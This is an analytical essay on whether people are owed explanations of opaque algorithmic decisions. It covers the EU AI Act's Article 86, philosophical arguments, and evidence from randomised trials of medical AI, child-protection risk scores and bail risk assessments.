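The EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation that also applies when a person makes the final decision. *Article 86* covers decisions that significantly affect someone in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. That person can demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision from the organisation that used the system. The article applies to most of the uses the Act lists as high-risk, such as choosing employees and judging whether people can repay loans.

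It is not clear whether anybody can use this right yet. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* (2026) confirms that the Act's general date of application is still 2 August 2026. But in July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the rules on high-risk systems. The law firm Cuatrecasas's *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that these rules now start on 2 December 2027 for the listed uses. Article 86 was not postponed, so it has formally applied since 2 August 2026. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that define those systems were postponed. A lender could therefore tell an applicant that no system counts as high-risk until December 2027, and courts would have to decide whether the lender was right.

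### Whether a justification is enough

Some philosophers reply that people who ask for an explanation really want a justification, meaning the facts that make the decision right. Suppose a program refuses a woman a loan partly because of her postcode, and she also has debts she can't repay. The refusal may be right because of the debts. Learning about them, unlike learning about the postcode, would help her judge whether the refusal was right and decide what to do next. If this reply is correct, a lender may use an opaque program as long as somebody can give good reasons for each decision.

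For planning, Vredenburgh wants nearly the same thing as the people who make this reply, since she asks for general facts about what leads people to repay loans. Lazar rejects the reply because, he says, a justification shows only that a decision was right, not how officials reached it or whether they had the authority to make it. But the facts he wants officials to disclose don't include the inner workings of the model either.

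The harder problem is that people can usually find a respectable reason for a decision after making it. An official could tell one defendant that two missed court dates are too many for release, and on the same day release another who has missed three. Each decision would look reasonable on its own. Someone who compared hundreds of such decisions would notice the inconsistency without examining how the program works, but a jailed defendant can't make that comparison.

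A justification also fails if the facts behind it are wrong. The Houston district could tell a teacher that it was dismissing her because her students had learned too little. That would be a good reason if it were true, but she complained that she had no way to check. So a justification can replace an explanation of how the model works only if the person affected can verify the facts it relies on and someone independent compares it with the reasons given in other cases.

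Buijsman proposes instead that people may use opaque systems for support as long as they can explain the final decision without mentioning the system's output. For example, a court might have a program check a criminal record for mistakes and leave the judge to choose and explain the sentence. This would satisfy most of the demands described so far, but the judge would no longer use the program's estimate of risk, which is the main benefit that supporters of prediction hope for.

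### What a right to explanation may cost

London's objection applies to laws as well as to hospitals. If a law forbade the ECG alert until somebody could explain each score, about seven more of every 1,000 patients like those in the Taiwanese trial would die within 90 days, assuming the trial's estimate is right.

Vredenburgh's argument doesn't lead to such a law, because she recognises a right to explanation only where its drawbacks are tolerable, and seven deaths per thousand patients would be hard to call tolerable. In lending, the harm is usually smaller, but there is some. The simple models in the American credit study predicted repayment less well, so a rule that allowed only such models would lead to more mistakes, including refusing loans to people who would have repaid them.

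The right may also protect people less than it appears to. Karlan and Kugelberg (2025) argue in *No right to an explanation* that no such right exists in most cases and for most kinds of explanation. *Paper in Philosophy and Phenomenological Research (2025)*, MINT's short summary of their article, says they find a general right often unnecessary, unfeasible or badly targeted. Vredenburgh admits that learning why the state refused a benefit is useless to a claimant who can't appeal. Going to court can also be slow. The CJEU took three years to answer the questions about the €10 phone contract that the Vienna court referred in February 2022.

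Ferreira's *Inscrutable processes* questions whether people lose much by following guidance they don't understand. A child who avoids a hot stove only because her parents told her to is as safe from burns as one who understands heat. Ferreira calls this mere conformity, and thinks it lets people benefit from far more reasoning than they could do themselves. Even judges sometimes accept another court's conclusion without examining its reasoning, because they lack expertise in the matter.

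Ferreira assumes that the guidance works and serves a worthwhile end. The child can also count on her parents to care whether she gets burnt. A defendant can't count on a court to look after him in the same way, because part of its job is to protect other people from him. Ferreira's argument is therefore strongest where the guidance is meant to benefit the person following it.

### A diagnosis, a loan and a prison term

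Nearly everyone in this debate accepts that the duty to explain varies between decisions, but differences in stakes don't account for the examples well. A wrong diagnosis can kill, while a refused phone contract is mostly a nuisance. Yet EU law gives the phone customer a firm right to an explanation, and Article 86 of the AI Act doesn't cover most diagnostic software, which the Act regulates as a product instead of placing it on the list that includes credit scoring.

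Vredenburgh also distinguishes decisions that impose harms or deal with entitlements from decisions that hand out benefits. She uses this distinction to make sense of American law, under which a lender must give the principal reasons for every refusal of credit, but an employer has to justify its hiring only when there is evidence of discrimination. But credit is probably no more of an entitlement than work. Her other suggestion, that an explanation matters less when people have alternatives, is more convincing. An applicant whom one bank refuses can try another if banks use different scoring models, but if they all buy the same score, one mistake can shut her out everywhere.

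To separate these factors, imagine that two hospitals use the same ECG network. In the first, a high score brings a patient extra attention. In the second, intensive care is full, and the doctors turn away patients whose scores suggest that they are likely to die anyway. In both hospitals, the network is equally accurate and patients' lives are at stake. But a patient refused a bed, or his family, would surely want to know why, and a good trial result would not be a complete answer, because the doctors are imposing a loss on him for the sake of other patients and he can't decline it.

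How much explanation people are owed seems to depend more on whether someone has the power to impose a result on them than on the stakes. A patient can usually reject a diagnosis or get a second opinion, so she mainly needs reasons when a choice depends on her own values, as it does for the woman with breast cancer. A loan applicant can't make a bank lend to her, but she can often apply elsewhere or try again later. She needs to know which facts counted against her, whether they are correct, and what she could change.

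A prisoner can't go elsewhere, and his sentence is also supposed to reflect what he did. Vredenburgh notes the widely accepted principle that punishment is legitimate only if people had the chance to avoid it by obeying the rules. The fuller COMPAS assessment, which the judge had in Loomis's case, takes into account facts such as whether a defendant's parents separated. These may well help predict crime, but a child can't do anything about them, and a man serving six years has good reason to ask whether they lengthened his sentence. Loomis could see his answers and his scores, but not how much each answer counted toward the scores.

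## Whether medical trials show that patients do better

London and Shah drew most of their examples from medicine, where the testing condition should be easiest to meet. Hospitals already run randomised trials and record deaths and illnesses, and doctors and patients mostly want the same result. If developers of medical systems seldom produce good evidence that patients do better, there is little reason to expect much better evidence from developers of credit scores.

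In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026) count an endpoint as patient-centred only if it directly reflects a patient's survival, safety, well-being or ability to function. Examples include deaths, strokes and proper measures of quality of life. Researchers more often measure intermediate outcomes, such as how many people get a diagnosis or how quickly a doctor reads a scan. Improving these may or may not lead to better health.

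### Breast screening in Sweden

In most European screening programmes, two radiologists read every mammogram, an X-ray of the breast. Radiologists are scarce, and the MASAI trial in Sweden tested a way to manage with fewer readings (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, 2023, *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*). After each scan, a computer randomly assigned the woman to ordinary double reading or to reading with Transpara, a commercial neural network that scores scans from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. In the Transpara group, one radiologist read the scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. Transpara also marked suspicious spots on scans that scored 8 or higher, but provided no other explanation for its scores. A radiologist always decided whether to call the woman back.

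Lång and colleagues deliberately let the radiologists see the scores, hoping they would read high-scoring scans more suspiciously and low-scoring ones less so. The scores were informative. Among the first 40,000 women in the Transpara group, radiologists found cancer in about one in 14 of those who scored 10 and one in 5,000 of those who scored 1 to 7. Radiologists also did 44% fewer readings in the Transpara group than in the control group.

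A single reader might miss cancers that a second would have caught, so the primary endpoint was the rate of interval cancers. These are cancers that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnosed before the next screening or within two years. They tend to have a worse prognosis than cancers found at screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports the final results. The researchers randomised 105,934 women and excluded 19 from the analysis. The raw counts below come from ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026).

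| | With Transpara | Ordinary double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers | 82 (1.55 per 1,000 women) | 93 (1.76 per 1,000 women) |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The ratio of the two interval cancer rates was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The researchers had decided beforehand to accept the new procedure if they could rule out an increase of more than 20%, or a ratio above 1.20 (a non-inferiority test). The whole interval lies below 1.20, so Transpara passed. The trial did not show that it was better than double reading, because the interval extends above 1. The data fit anything from a fall of 35% to a rise of 18%, and if the two procedures were equally good, chance would still produce a gap at least as wide as the one observed about 41% of the time. The 12% reduction, which ecancer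 reports without mentioning this uncertainty, is only the best single estimate. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by a panel of experts, correctly calls it nonsignificant.

The 20% margin was also a value judgement. It would have allowed up to 35 extra interval cancers per 100,000 women in return for nearly halving the radiologists' reading. Lång and colleagues say they considered this trade-off when they set the margin. But the health service gets most of the saving while the women bear the risk, and some of them might have wanted a stricter margin.

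The difference in sensitivity is less likely to be due to chance (p = 0.031), but it is hard to interpret because the researchers could count only interval cancers as missed. Radiologists found 76 more cancers with Transpara, yet only 11 fewer appeared between screenings. Many of the others might have surfaced later, in which case the women may benefit from early treatment. Some may be overdiagnoses, cancers that would never have caused harm. Even if all 76 had been harmless and Transpara had prevented no interval cancers, sensitivity would still have risen from 73.8% to 78.4%.

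That is an extreme case, and some of the evidence points the other way. Gommers and colleagues found the gain in sensitivity among invasive cancers but not among in situ cancers, which have not spread into surrounding tissue and are more often harmless. The expert panel also thinks the extra cancers, most of them small and invasive, suggest a real benefit. In the trial's early results, though, 22 of the 41 extra cancers were in situ, and Lång and colleagues themselves worried about overdiagnosis. Sánchez (2026) notes in *Augmentation or erosion?* that none of the trial's analyses used overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer as an endpoint.

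All the readings took place at one Swedish unit, with one make of X-ray machine, one version of Transpara and mostly experienced radiologists. The researchers did not collect data on race or ethnicity, so we can't tell from the trial whether Transpara works badly for some ethnic group. Even so, the evidence from MASAI is stronger than the evidence for almost any other opaque system. The trial was very large and had no exclusion criteria, and only 127 of the first 80,160 women who came for screening declined to take part.

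### More diagnoses and better health

Few medical systems have undergone a comparable test. *Artificial intelligence in cardiovascular care* (Ong, Ang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 31 randomised trials of AI for diseases of the heart and circulation. In 22 of them (71%), researchers reported a significant benefit on the primary endpoint, but most of these endpoints were intermediate. For example, six trials measured how long a procedure took, and AI saved time in all six.

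Only three of the trials used what doctors call a hard endpoint. The Taiwanese trial of the ECG alert counted deaths. In another trial, some Chinese hospitals used software that advised doctors on treating stroke. Over three months, their rate of new strokes, heart attacks and deaths from vascular disease was about a quarter lower than in hospitals without it. In the third, AI helped doctors decide which heart tissue to destroy in patients with persistent atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, and the condition came back much less often. All three trials found a benefit, which is encouraging, but the systems were so different that the results are weak evidence that another system would help patients.

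An intermediate outcome can improve a great deal without any visible effect on survival. In a trial mentioned earlier, researchers in Taiwan tested another ECG tool, this one for detecting weakly pumping hearts, on 13,631 patients. Patients whose doctors had the tool got new diagnoses at 1.5 times the usual rate, but the trial found no reduction in deaths, which nobody could have predicted from the rise in diagnoses.

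Ong and colleagues judged only seven of the 31 trials (23%) to have a low risk of bias. Doctors and patients usually knew whether the AI was being used, which matters little when researchers count deaths but more when the endpoint depends on a doctor's judgement. Half of the trials that stated a follow-up period followed patients for six months or less. Ten reports didn't specify what kind of algorithm the researchers had tested. When Ong and colleagues pooled three trials of systems that analyse images, major events such as heart attacks and deaths fell by 26%, but the result was no longer statistically significant if they left out any one of the three.

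Trials in other parts of medicine seem to show similar results. In *Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Healthcare*, Ceccarelli, Montagnani and colleagues (2026) reviewed 54 randomised trials and classified 40 as positive, nine as neutral, four as mixed and one as negative. They rated the risk of bias as low in 16 trials and high in 12. The tally somewhat overstates the evidence for predictive systems, because 22 of the trials tested chatbots and similar programs that coach patients, and because the reviewers counted accurate diagnosis as a clinical outcome. One study of 6,848 American patients with pneumonia reported 38% lower odds of dying within 30 days, but it was among the trials rated as having a high risk of bias.

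When a system made no difference, staff had often ignored it. In Denmark, a program that monitored emergency calls recognised 85% of cardiac arrests, but dispatchers frequently disregarded its alerts. Dispatchers already recognised about nine in ten without it, and the alerts did not significantly improve that rate. In an American trial, a program found 4.6 times as many diagnoses missing from patients' records as the usual method, but doctors accepted only 22% of its alerts, and the quality of care didn't measurably improve.

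### A stethoscope that doctors stopped using

Low use also complicates the largest trial in the cardiovascular review, which supplied 92% of the review's patients. In *Triple cardiovascular disease detection with an artificial intelligence-enabled stethoscope (TRICORDER)*, Kelshiker, Bächtiger and colleagues (2026) randomly chose which of 205 British general practices, with about 1.55 million registered patients in total, would receive an AI stethoscope. The device records the heart's sounds and electrical activity for 15 seconds, and three algorithms then give yes-or-no results for a weakly pumping heart, atrial fibrillation and valve disease. After a year, practices with the device were diagnosing heart failure at 0.94 times the rate of the others (confidence interval 0.86 to 1.02). Hinze reports in *Use of AI-enabled stethoscopes in primary care examined* that diagnoses of the other two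 conditions didn't rise significantly either.

The researchers mainly blame low use. In *AI-enabled stethoscopes show promise for improving diagnosis of cardiovascular conditions*, Kelshiker told Medcalf that the device added steps to an appointment and didn't connect well with electronic health records. According to the British Heart Foundation's *AI stethoscope can detect three heart conditions in 15 seconds*, 70% of the practices had stopped using it or seldom used it after 12 months. Doctors examined 12,725 patients with it, fewer than 2% of registered patients.

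Those patients were 2.33 times as likely to be diagnosed with heart failure as similar patients in the other practices (confidence interval 1.28 to 4.26). The BBC and the Guardian reported the trial as a success based on such figures in August 2025, months before the main result appeared. In StatsChat's *Waiting for the details* (2026), the biostatistician Thomas Lumley explains why these figures are weaker evidence than the main result. The trial assigned the device to practices at random, but doctors chose which patients to examine with it, and they presumably used it more when they already suspected heart trouble. The researchers looked for control patients with similar records, but the records may not include a doctor's suspicions. They also had usable data on only about half of the people examined.

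A rough calculation suggests that low use is only part of the explanation, because it could account for the result if the device helps modestly, but probably not if it doubles diagnoses. Suppose that without the device, the examined patients would have accounted for 5% of all new heart failure diagnoses, which is more than their share of the population because doctors used the device on people with symptoms such as breathlessness. If the device multiplied their diagnoses by 2.33, the total would rise by nearly 7%, but the randomised comparison makes even a 2% rise look unlikely. If it multiplied them by 1.28, the total would rise by only 1.4%, which the trial could easily have missed.

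A practice deciding whether to buy the stethoscope should go by the randomised result, since its doctors are likely to be as busy as those in the trial. If they did use it more, they would get more false alarms, because two-thirds of the people it flagged for heart failure did not have it.

Hatherley and colleagues worry that doctors will neglect systems they don't understand. Doctors in this trial did neglect the system, but the obstacles they reported concerned their workflow, and a written explanation of each result would have given them more to read.

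### How many medical systems have a randomised trial

Most medical AI has never been through a trial of any kind. Abulibdeh and colleagues examined all 1,357 AI devices that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised by December 5, 2025, and could link 34 (2.5%) to a registered trial. Since 62% of the linked studies were observational, at most 13 devices (about 1%) had a randomised trial by this count. Three devices (0.2%) had a study with a patient-centred endpoint.

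Lin, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, found a similar figure in the FDA's summaries of 691 devices cleared by July 2023. Six of the 691 summaries (0.9%) reported data from a randomised trial. The paper gives this as 1.6% because it counts only the 368 summaries that stated a study design.

Both counts probably miss some trials, because both teams relied on FDA documents. A university may test a device years after the FDA has cleared it, and the original summary won't include the result. An earlier count, reported by MedTech Dive, found 22 devices with randomised trials among 292 that had validation data. Even if the true share is several times higher than 1%, the great majority of devices have no such evidence.

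The FDA seldom demands trial evidence that patients do better. For 97% of the devices that Lin and colleagues studied, developers had to show only that the product was substantially equivalent to one already on the market, which may never have had a trial itself. Abulibdeh and colleagues add that insurers often pay for a cleared device even if no one has shown that it helps patients. A developer who pays for a large trial therefore risks an embarrassing result and may gain little from a good one.

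Not every device needs a trial. THINQ, a device in Lin and colleagues' sample, analyses brain scans, and its developer tested it against scans that experts had labelled. This may be enough for a tool that only measures things, but some developers haven't done even that much. In almost a quarter of the submissions for 903 devices, the developer told the FDA that it had conducted no clinical performance study (RAPS, 2025). Ren, Fraser and Caiani (2026) found that devices with missing information about such studies were more likely to be recalled.

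### What a patient could ask of a trial

A trial could give a woman good reason not to mind that nobody can explain the score a network gives her mammogram, but it would have to measure something she cares about, or an intermediate outcome that other research has firmly tied to it. Deaths from breast cancer would be ideal, but they are too rare for most trials. Interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings, are a reasonable substitute, because a woman who has one is ill and her screening failed to detect it. The number of cancers found is a worse substitute, because overdiagnosis increases it. To have the usual 80% chance of detecting a 12% fall even in interval cancers, researchers would need about 1.2 million women, eleven times as many as in the MASAI trial.

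The result would also have to apply to her, so she would want to know that the trial included enough women of her age and background and that her clinic uses the network as the researchers did. MASAI did not test, for example, letting the network dismiss low-scoring scans without a radiologist looking at them. The confidence interval would also have to exclude any harm large enough to matter to her, which may be less than the 20% the researchers were prepared to accept.

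Even a result like that would not show whether she needed to accept an unexplained score, because neither MASAI nor the Taiwanese trial had an arm with an interpretable model. If women did clearly better with the opaque network than with an interpretable model, she would have a good reason to accept the network, and an explanation of her score would add little to her decision to be screened. She might still want an explanation if the radiologist found something, because she would then have to choose between treatments that the trial had not compared.

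## Whether the outcome measured is the one that matters

In breast screening, patients, doctors and researchers agree that cancer is bad, so they argue only about how well the measured outcome tracks it. In child protection and criminal justice, people also disagree about which outcomes are good. When an agency places a child in foster care, one observer may think the child was rescued, while another thinks the family was broken up because it was poor. Researchers can count these placements exactly and still not know whether more of them would be better.

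### A risk score for child protection in Colorado

When someone in the United States reports possible child abuse or neglect, a local agency decides whether to investigate. In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) tested a predictive system for this decision in a large Colorado county between November 2020 and March 2022. Their analysis included 4,681 children. Teams of about six social workers met each weekday morning to discuss new reports, and they sent an investigator in about 30% of cases. Families who were not investigated often never learned that anyone had reported them.

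The team could see a risk score for some households, chosen at random, but not for others. The score, from 1 to 20, predicted how likely the agency was to remove the child from home within two years. A score of 1 meant a chance below 0.5%, a score of 15 meant 14%, and a score of 20 meant 48%. When scores were shown, the team saw one for each child and a chart of these percentages, but no explanation of any score. Workers knew roughly what went into the score. The model was a weighted sum of several hundred facts, mostly about the household's past contact with the agency, and it did not use the new allegation. Workers could disregard the score, but they wrote it in their notes in at least 73% of the cases where they had it.

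Grimon and Mills wanted an outcome that did not depend on the agency's own decisions, so they obtained statewide hospital records. They combined six kinds of event that can point to abuse or neglect, such as injuries and avoidable emergency visits, into a harm index. Among children whose teams had the score, the index was 0.05 standard deviations lower (p = 0.046) and admissions for injuries were 21% lower (p = 0.068). About two-thirds fewer children fell in the worst 1% of the index. The total number of hospital visits hardly changed.

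The 21% comes from the revision of February 2026. In the version that Grimon and Mills released a year earlier, the fall in injury admissions was 29% and clearly significant. The main change is that the revision includes all 4,681 children, while the earlier version included only the 3,431 reported in the first year of the trial, a restriction that was not in the registered plan. Grimon and Mills left out the later children because the hospital records stopped in June 2022, which gave little time to observe them, and because the agency made the score available for everyone when the trial ended. A rough calculation suggests that including these children doesn't explain the whole difference, because if the score had made no difference for them, the 29% would have fallen only to about 27%. The late group may have done slightly worse with the score by chance, or the two versions may count visits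 differently.

The lower figure is better because it leaves out fewer of the randomly assigned children, although it probably understates the score's longer-term effect. It is also uncertain, since the 95% confidence interval implied by the paper's figures runs from a fall of about 44% to a rise of about 2%. Grimon and Mills had not decided in advance how to combine the hospital outcomes, although other methods gave similar results. Programming errors by the organisation that ran the randomisation also moved some children from the control group to the treatment group. If none of those children had gone to hospital for anything in the index, the result for the index would no longer be significant (p = 0.10).

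Surprisingly, workers with the score investigated about as many families as those without it, and no more of the high-scoring ones, so they did not get these results by following the score. They seem to have chosen better on other grounds, since investigators found injuries on about 11% of the children they visited, compared with 6% when the team had no score. Teams with the score also mentioned siblings, custody and recent changes more often in their notes. Grimon and Mills think the score saved workers from having to piece together a family's history and left them more attention for the new allegation. They can't rule out that any number on the screen would have worked as a reminder, much as a cruder prompt might have worked in the Taiwanese hospitals.

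The paper also says that the score reduced surveillance of Black children, but only 170 of the children were recorded as Black, and the agency had no record of race for 29%. Without the score, teams investigated Black children 19 percentage points more often than other children at the same level of predicted risk. Among children with below-median scores, seeing the score narrowed the racial gap by 40 points, a statistically significant change (p = 0.03). Across all children it narrowed the gap by 13 points, with a standard error of 11, and the change was not significant in Grimon and Mills's preregistered analysis. Differences in hospital harm also narrowed for Black, Hispanic and poorer children and for girls, but none of those four changes was significant. The score may well have spared some Black families an investigation, but the trial included too few of them to estimate how many.

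### The harms that the headline results leave out

*Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) reports a second trial, of 4,752 referrals of children over 14 months in Northampton County. Supervisors decide which cases need closer scrutiny, and some of them received a risk score along with the usual records. This time the decisions followed the score. Foster placements and services increased for the children at highest predicted risk and changed little for the others. Fewer reports of maltreatment followed, and there was no evidence that racial disparities widened.

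Whether that is a success depends on whether the extra placements were justified. If the children were in serious danger, the score may have saved some of them from terrible harm. Otherwise, the county separated them from their parents for nothing. We can't tell which from the fall in later reports, because some of it could result from the placements themselves. A child in foster care no longer lives with the parents whom a teacher or neighbour might have reported. Reports are also a doubtful measure of abuse. *Summarizing Recent Research on Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare* (2024), from Allegheny County's human services department in Pennsylvania, explains that the first version of the county's model predicted both new reports and removals. The county later stopped predicting new reports because a high score could reflect something other than serious abuse or neglect.

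Hospital records are a better measure, but they capture only one side of the decision. Grimon and Mills make this plain in the mathematical model that accompanies their trial. Let *p* be a child's true risk minus the risk that the workers estimate. The harm to the child is then

*H*(*p*) = *p*² if *p* > 0, and 0 otherwise

In Grimon and Mills's equation, a child is harmed if workers underestimate the risk, and large underestimates are much worse than small ones. If workers overestimate the risk, the agency wastes time and money and may face a lawsuit, but the child is not harmed. Grimon and Mills chose this form for simplicity. It leaves out the harm to parents wrongly suspected of abuse, who would probably want it included.

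*Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State* (Haim and Vaithianathan, 2026) describes needless investigations as burdensome and often stigmatising. A fuller account would include the fear of a child questioned about her parents, the time and reputation the parents lose, and the effect on a family that stops asking for help for fear of another report. For children who are removed, it would include the separation and how they fare in foster care. Neither trial's headline results include any of this.

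The omission matters less in Colorado than in Northampton, because the Colorado teams investigated no more families overall. The burden of investigation shifted from some families to others and, if the hospital results are right, towards children in more danger. The effect on removals is harder to judge. Without the score, the agency removed 3.5% of the children at some point. The estimate with the score is slightly higher, but the data are consistent with anything from 2.3% to 5.2%. The trial was too small to rule out a rise to 5.2%, which would be a large change for the families concerned.

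Haim and Vaithianathan's own study shows how much the choice of outcome can matter. (Vaithianathan led the development of the Colorado score.) In another large county in the western United States, staff could see a similar score at morning meetings but not at afternoon ones. Across about 130,000 records, teams with the score investigated slightly fewer low-scoring families and more often chose the less intrusive kind of investigation. The study found no such effect for high-risk cases. These results would matter little to someone who counts only injured children, but a family that avoided a pointless visit would consider it a benefit.

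### Bail decisions in Dane County

In a bail hearing, the court weighs the two kinds of harm more openly. The judge can release an arrested person on a signed promise to return, or demand cash first. The judge tries to prevent missed court dates and new crimes without being harsher than necessary to people who have not been convicted.

*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) describes the Dane County trial. A clerk numbered cases in the order they arrived, and the judge received the Public Safety Assessment only if the number was even. Prosecutors could not see the numbers in advance, so they had no way to steer a case into either group. The first year's data cover 1,891 people.

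| | Score shown | Score not shown |
|---|---|---|
| Judge demanded cash | 25.6% | 25.2% |
| Missed a court date | 29.7% | 29.3% |
| Committed a new crime | 27.3% | 28.0% |
| Committed a new violent crime | 6.3% | 5.2% |

The percentages are calculated from the counts in the paper. None of the differences is large enough to distinguish from chance. Opacity can't explain this result, because the rules for calculating the scores are public and the printout showed the age and criminal record behind them. Showing judges the reasons for a score did not ensure a benefit, but the trial can't show that it made no difference, because no judge received an equally accurate score without the reasons.

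Dane County is not unusual. In *Man and Machine*, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) reviewed research on risk scores in criminal courts and concluded that the scores have had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing decisions.

### What a detained person would have done

To say whether a judge decides well, researchers have to count mistakes, and they can see only some of them. Suppose a judge hears 100 cases, jails 30 people and releases 70, of whom 14 commit a new crime:

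| Judge's decision | New crime if released | No new crime if released |
|---|---|---|
| Released (70) | 14 | 56 |
| Jailed (30) | unknown | unknown |

The 14 are mistakes of leniency. Jailing someone who would have done nothing wrong if released is a mistake of severity, but nobody can observe what the people in jail would have done. There could be anywhere from 0 to 30 such mistakes, so the judge's error rate could be anywhere from 14% to 44%. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, because the decision determines which cases have an observed outcome, or label. It also affects child protection, since nobody finds out what would have happened at home to a child the agency removed.

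Randomisation solves part of the problem. Let *T* be the number of people out of 100 who would commit a crime if released. Of the 30 in jail, *T* − 14 would have done so and 44 − *T* would not. Adding the 14 mistakes of leniency gives

14 + (44 − *T*) = 58 − *T*

mistakes in total. Now suppose that in another 100 cases, which chance has assigned to a judge with a risk score, the judge jails 25 people and releases 75, of whom 13 commit a crime. The same reasoning gives 51 − *T* mistakes. Because chance formed the groups, *T* should be about the same in both. It therefore cancels out, and the judge with the score makes seven fewer mistakes per 100 cases, whatever *T* is.

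Ben-Michael and colleagues prove a general version of this result, assuming also that the score affects what people do only through the judge's decision. That assumption would fail if, for example, hearing the judge read out his score frightened a defendant into behaving. They apply the result to Dane County, with cash bail in place of jail. The raw counts for new crimes imply 1.7 fewer mistakes per 100 cases with the score, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 9 fewer to 5.5 more. The trial is therefore not good evidence that the score helped, but it doesn't rule out a useful improvement.

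Randomisation does not show how often either kind of judge is wrong, because that still depends on *T*. It also doesn't directly test the algorithm on its own, since no defendant in Dane County had his bail set by the algorithm alone. Ben-Michael and colleagues could only calculate limits on how the algorithm would have compared with the judge. For missed court dates and violent crimes, these limits were narrow enough to support their finding that the algorithm alone would have done worse.

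Nor does randomisation say how bad each mistake is. The count above treats jailing a harmless person as exactly as bad as releasing someone who commits a crime, and few people believe that for every crime. If a needless demand for cash counts as a loss of 1 and a new crime as a loss of *c*, a judge who wants the smallest expected loss should demand cash when the probability of a new crime is above

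1/(1 + *c*)

If a crime by a released defendant is as bad as detaining someone who would not have committed one, the threshold for detention is a 50% risk. If the crime is four times as bad, the threshold is 20%, and if it is nine times as bad, 10%. Two judges who agree about every defendant's risk could still disagree about half of their decisions because they weigh these harms differently. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi therefore call the choice of threshold normative, not empirical. Imai and colleagues calculated how bad each outcome would have to be for the assessment's recommendations to be sensible. They found that the recommendations may be too severe unless a community considers new crimes and missed court dates sufficiently bad.

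### Predicting cost instead of illness

A badly chosen outcome is more dangerous when it looks like a technical detail than when people can see that they disagree about values, as they can in bail cases. The best-known example is a program that American health systems used to choose patients for extra help, such as additional attention from nurses. Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues examined it in 2019 in *Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm Used to Manage the Health of Populations*.

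The hospitals wanted to find the patients who would need the most care. The developer trained the program to predict each patient's costs for the coming year, which are easy to measure and usually rise with illness. But the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, partly because Black patients had more difficulty getting care. Suppose the system spends $2,000 a year for each chronic illness a white patient has and $1,600 for each one a Black patient has. A white patient with four illnesses and a Black patient with five then both cost $8,000, and an accurate program gives them the same score.

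An ordinary accuracy test compares predicted costs with actual costs, and the program passed it for both groups. An error profile based on costs would also have looked fair. The problem appeared only when Obermeyer and colleagues compared the scores with patients' illnesses. At the score that triggered automatic enrolment, Black patients had about 26% more chronic illnesses than white patients. Removing this disparity would have raised the Black share of those enrolled from 17.7% to 46.5%.

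An explanation of a patient's score might not have exposed the fault either. A doctor who learned that a patient scored low because of low past spending could easily have taken the low spending as a sign of good health. She needed to know what the program predicted to suspect a problem, and confirming it required data on an outcome that the developer had not used.

The developer repeated the analysis on its own data and found the same bias. The researchers then worked with the developer to build a version that predicted a mixture of cost and health, which reduced the bias by 84%. In October 2019, New York's insurance and health regulators asked UnitedHealth, whose subsidiary Optum sold the program, to show that the program did not discriminate or to stop using it. In 2024 the US health department adopted a rule that forbids discrimination through such tools and tells hospitals to look for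 ones that use race, sex, age and similar characteristics as inputs. Hospitals following that rule could have missed this program, because it did not use race as an input.

The same is true of the reassurance that child protection models leave race out. Baron told StateScoop that the models leave it out and that they haven't increased racial disparities in foster placements. The second point is much stronger. The Colorado score predicts removal, based on the agency's own past decisions. If the agency used to remove Black children too readily, other facts about their families could carry that pattern into the score, even without race as an input. Grimon and Mills ran the kind of check that exposed the problem with the cost program. They compared the scores with hospital records, which the developers didn't have, and found that children with higher scores suffered more harm in each of the main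 racial and ethnic groups. This is good evidence that the score measures something real, but it doesn't show that equal scores mean equal danger for every group. The trial could hardly have shown that with 170 Black children.

### Who should choose the endpoint

The decision-maker knows the work and pays for the system, but its interests can distort its choice of which outcome to measure. Court officials, for example, may fear blame if a released defendant commits a crime. Haim and Vaithianathan expect child protection agencies to investigate too much for a similar reason, since a child's death after an ignored report brings bad publicity. An agency choosing alone might count every missed case of abuse but few of the needless visits. Researchers, meanwhile, tend to measure whatever the records contain. They can count broken bones from hospital records, but no comparable database records how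 frightened children are when a stranger asks about their parents.

Some legislatures have already partly decided which outcomes matter. Imai and colleagues note that Arizona and Iowa told judges to consider both new crimes and missed court dates at bail hearings, while New York's law mentioned only missed court dates. A score whose only effect was to prevent new crimes would have succeeded by Arizona's standard but been irrelevant to New York's. For decisions that the state imposes on people, an elected body has the best claim to set these priorities, because those affected can't choose a different decision-maker. It should hear from them first, including parents whom an agency has investigated and adults who grew up in foster care, and it should decide before anyone has seen the results, so that no side can pick the outcome that favours it.

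Research can settle some disputes about which outcome to measure, such as whether new reports track serious abuse, or whether children do better after removal than similar children who stay at home. It cannot settle how many needless investigations are worth making to prevent one serious injury, but researchers can report how many more are made for each injury prevented. If a score led to five fewer serious injuries and 60 more investigations of safe families per 1,000 reports, the public could debate whether preventing one injury justifies 12 such investigations. Combining the two outcomes into a single index hides this figure, because whoever builds the index has already chosen how much weight to give each outcome.

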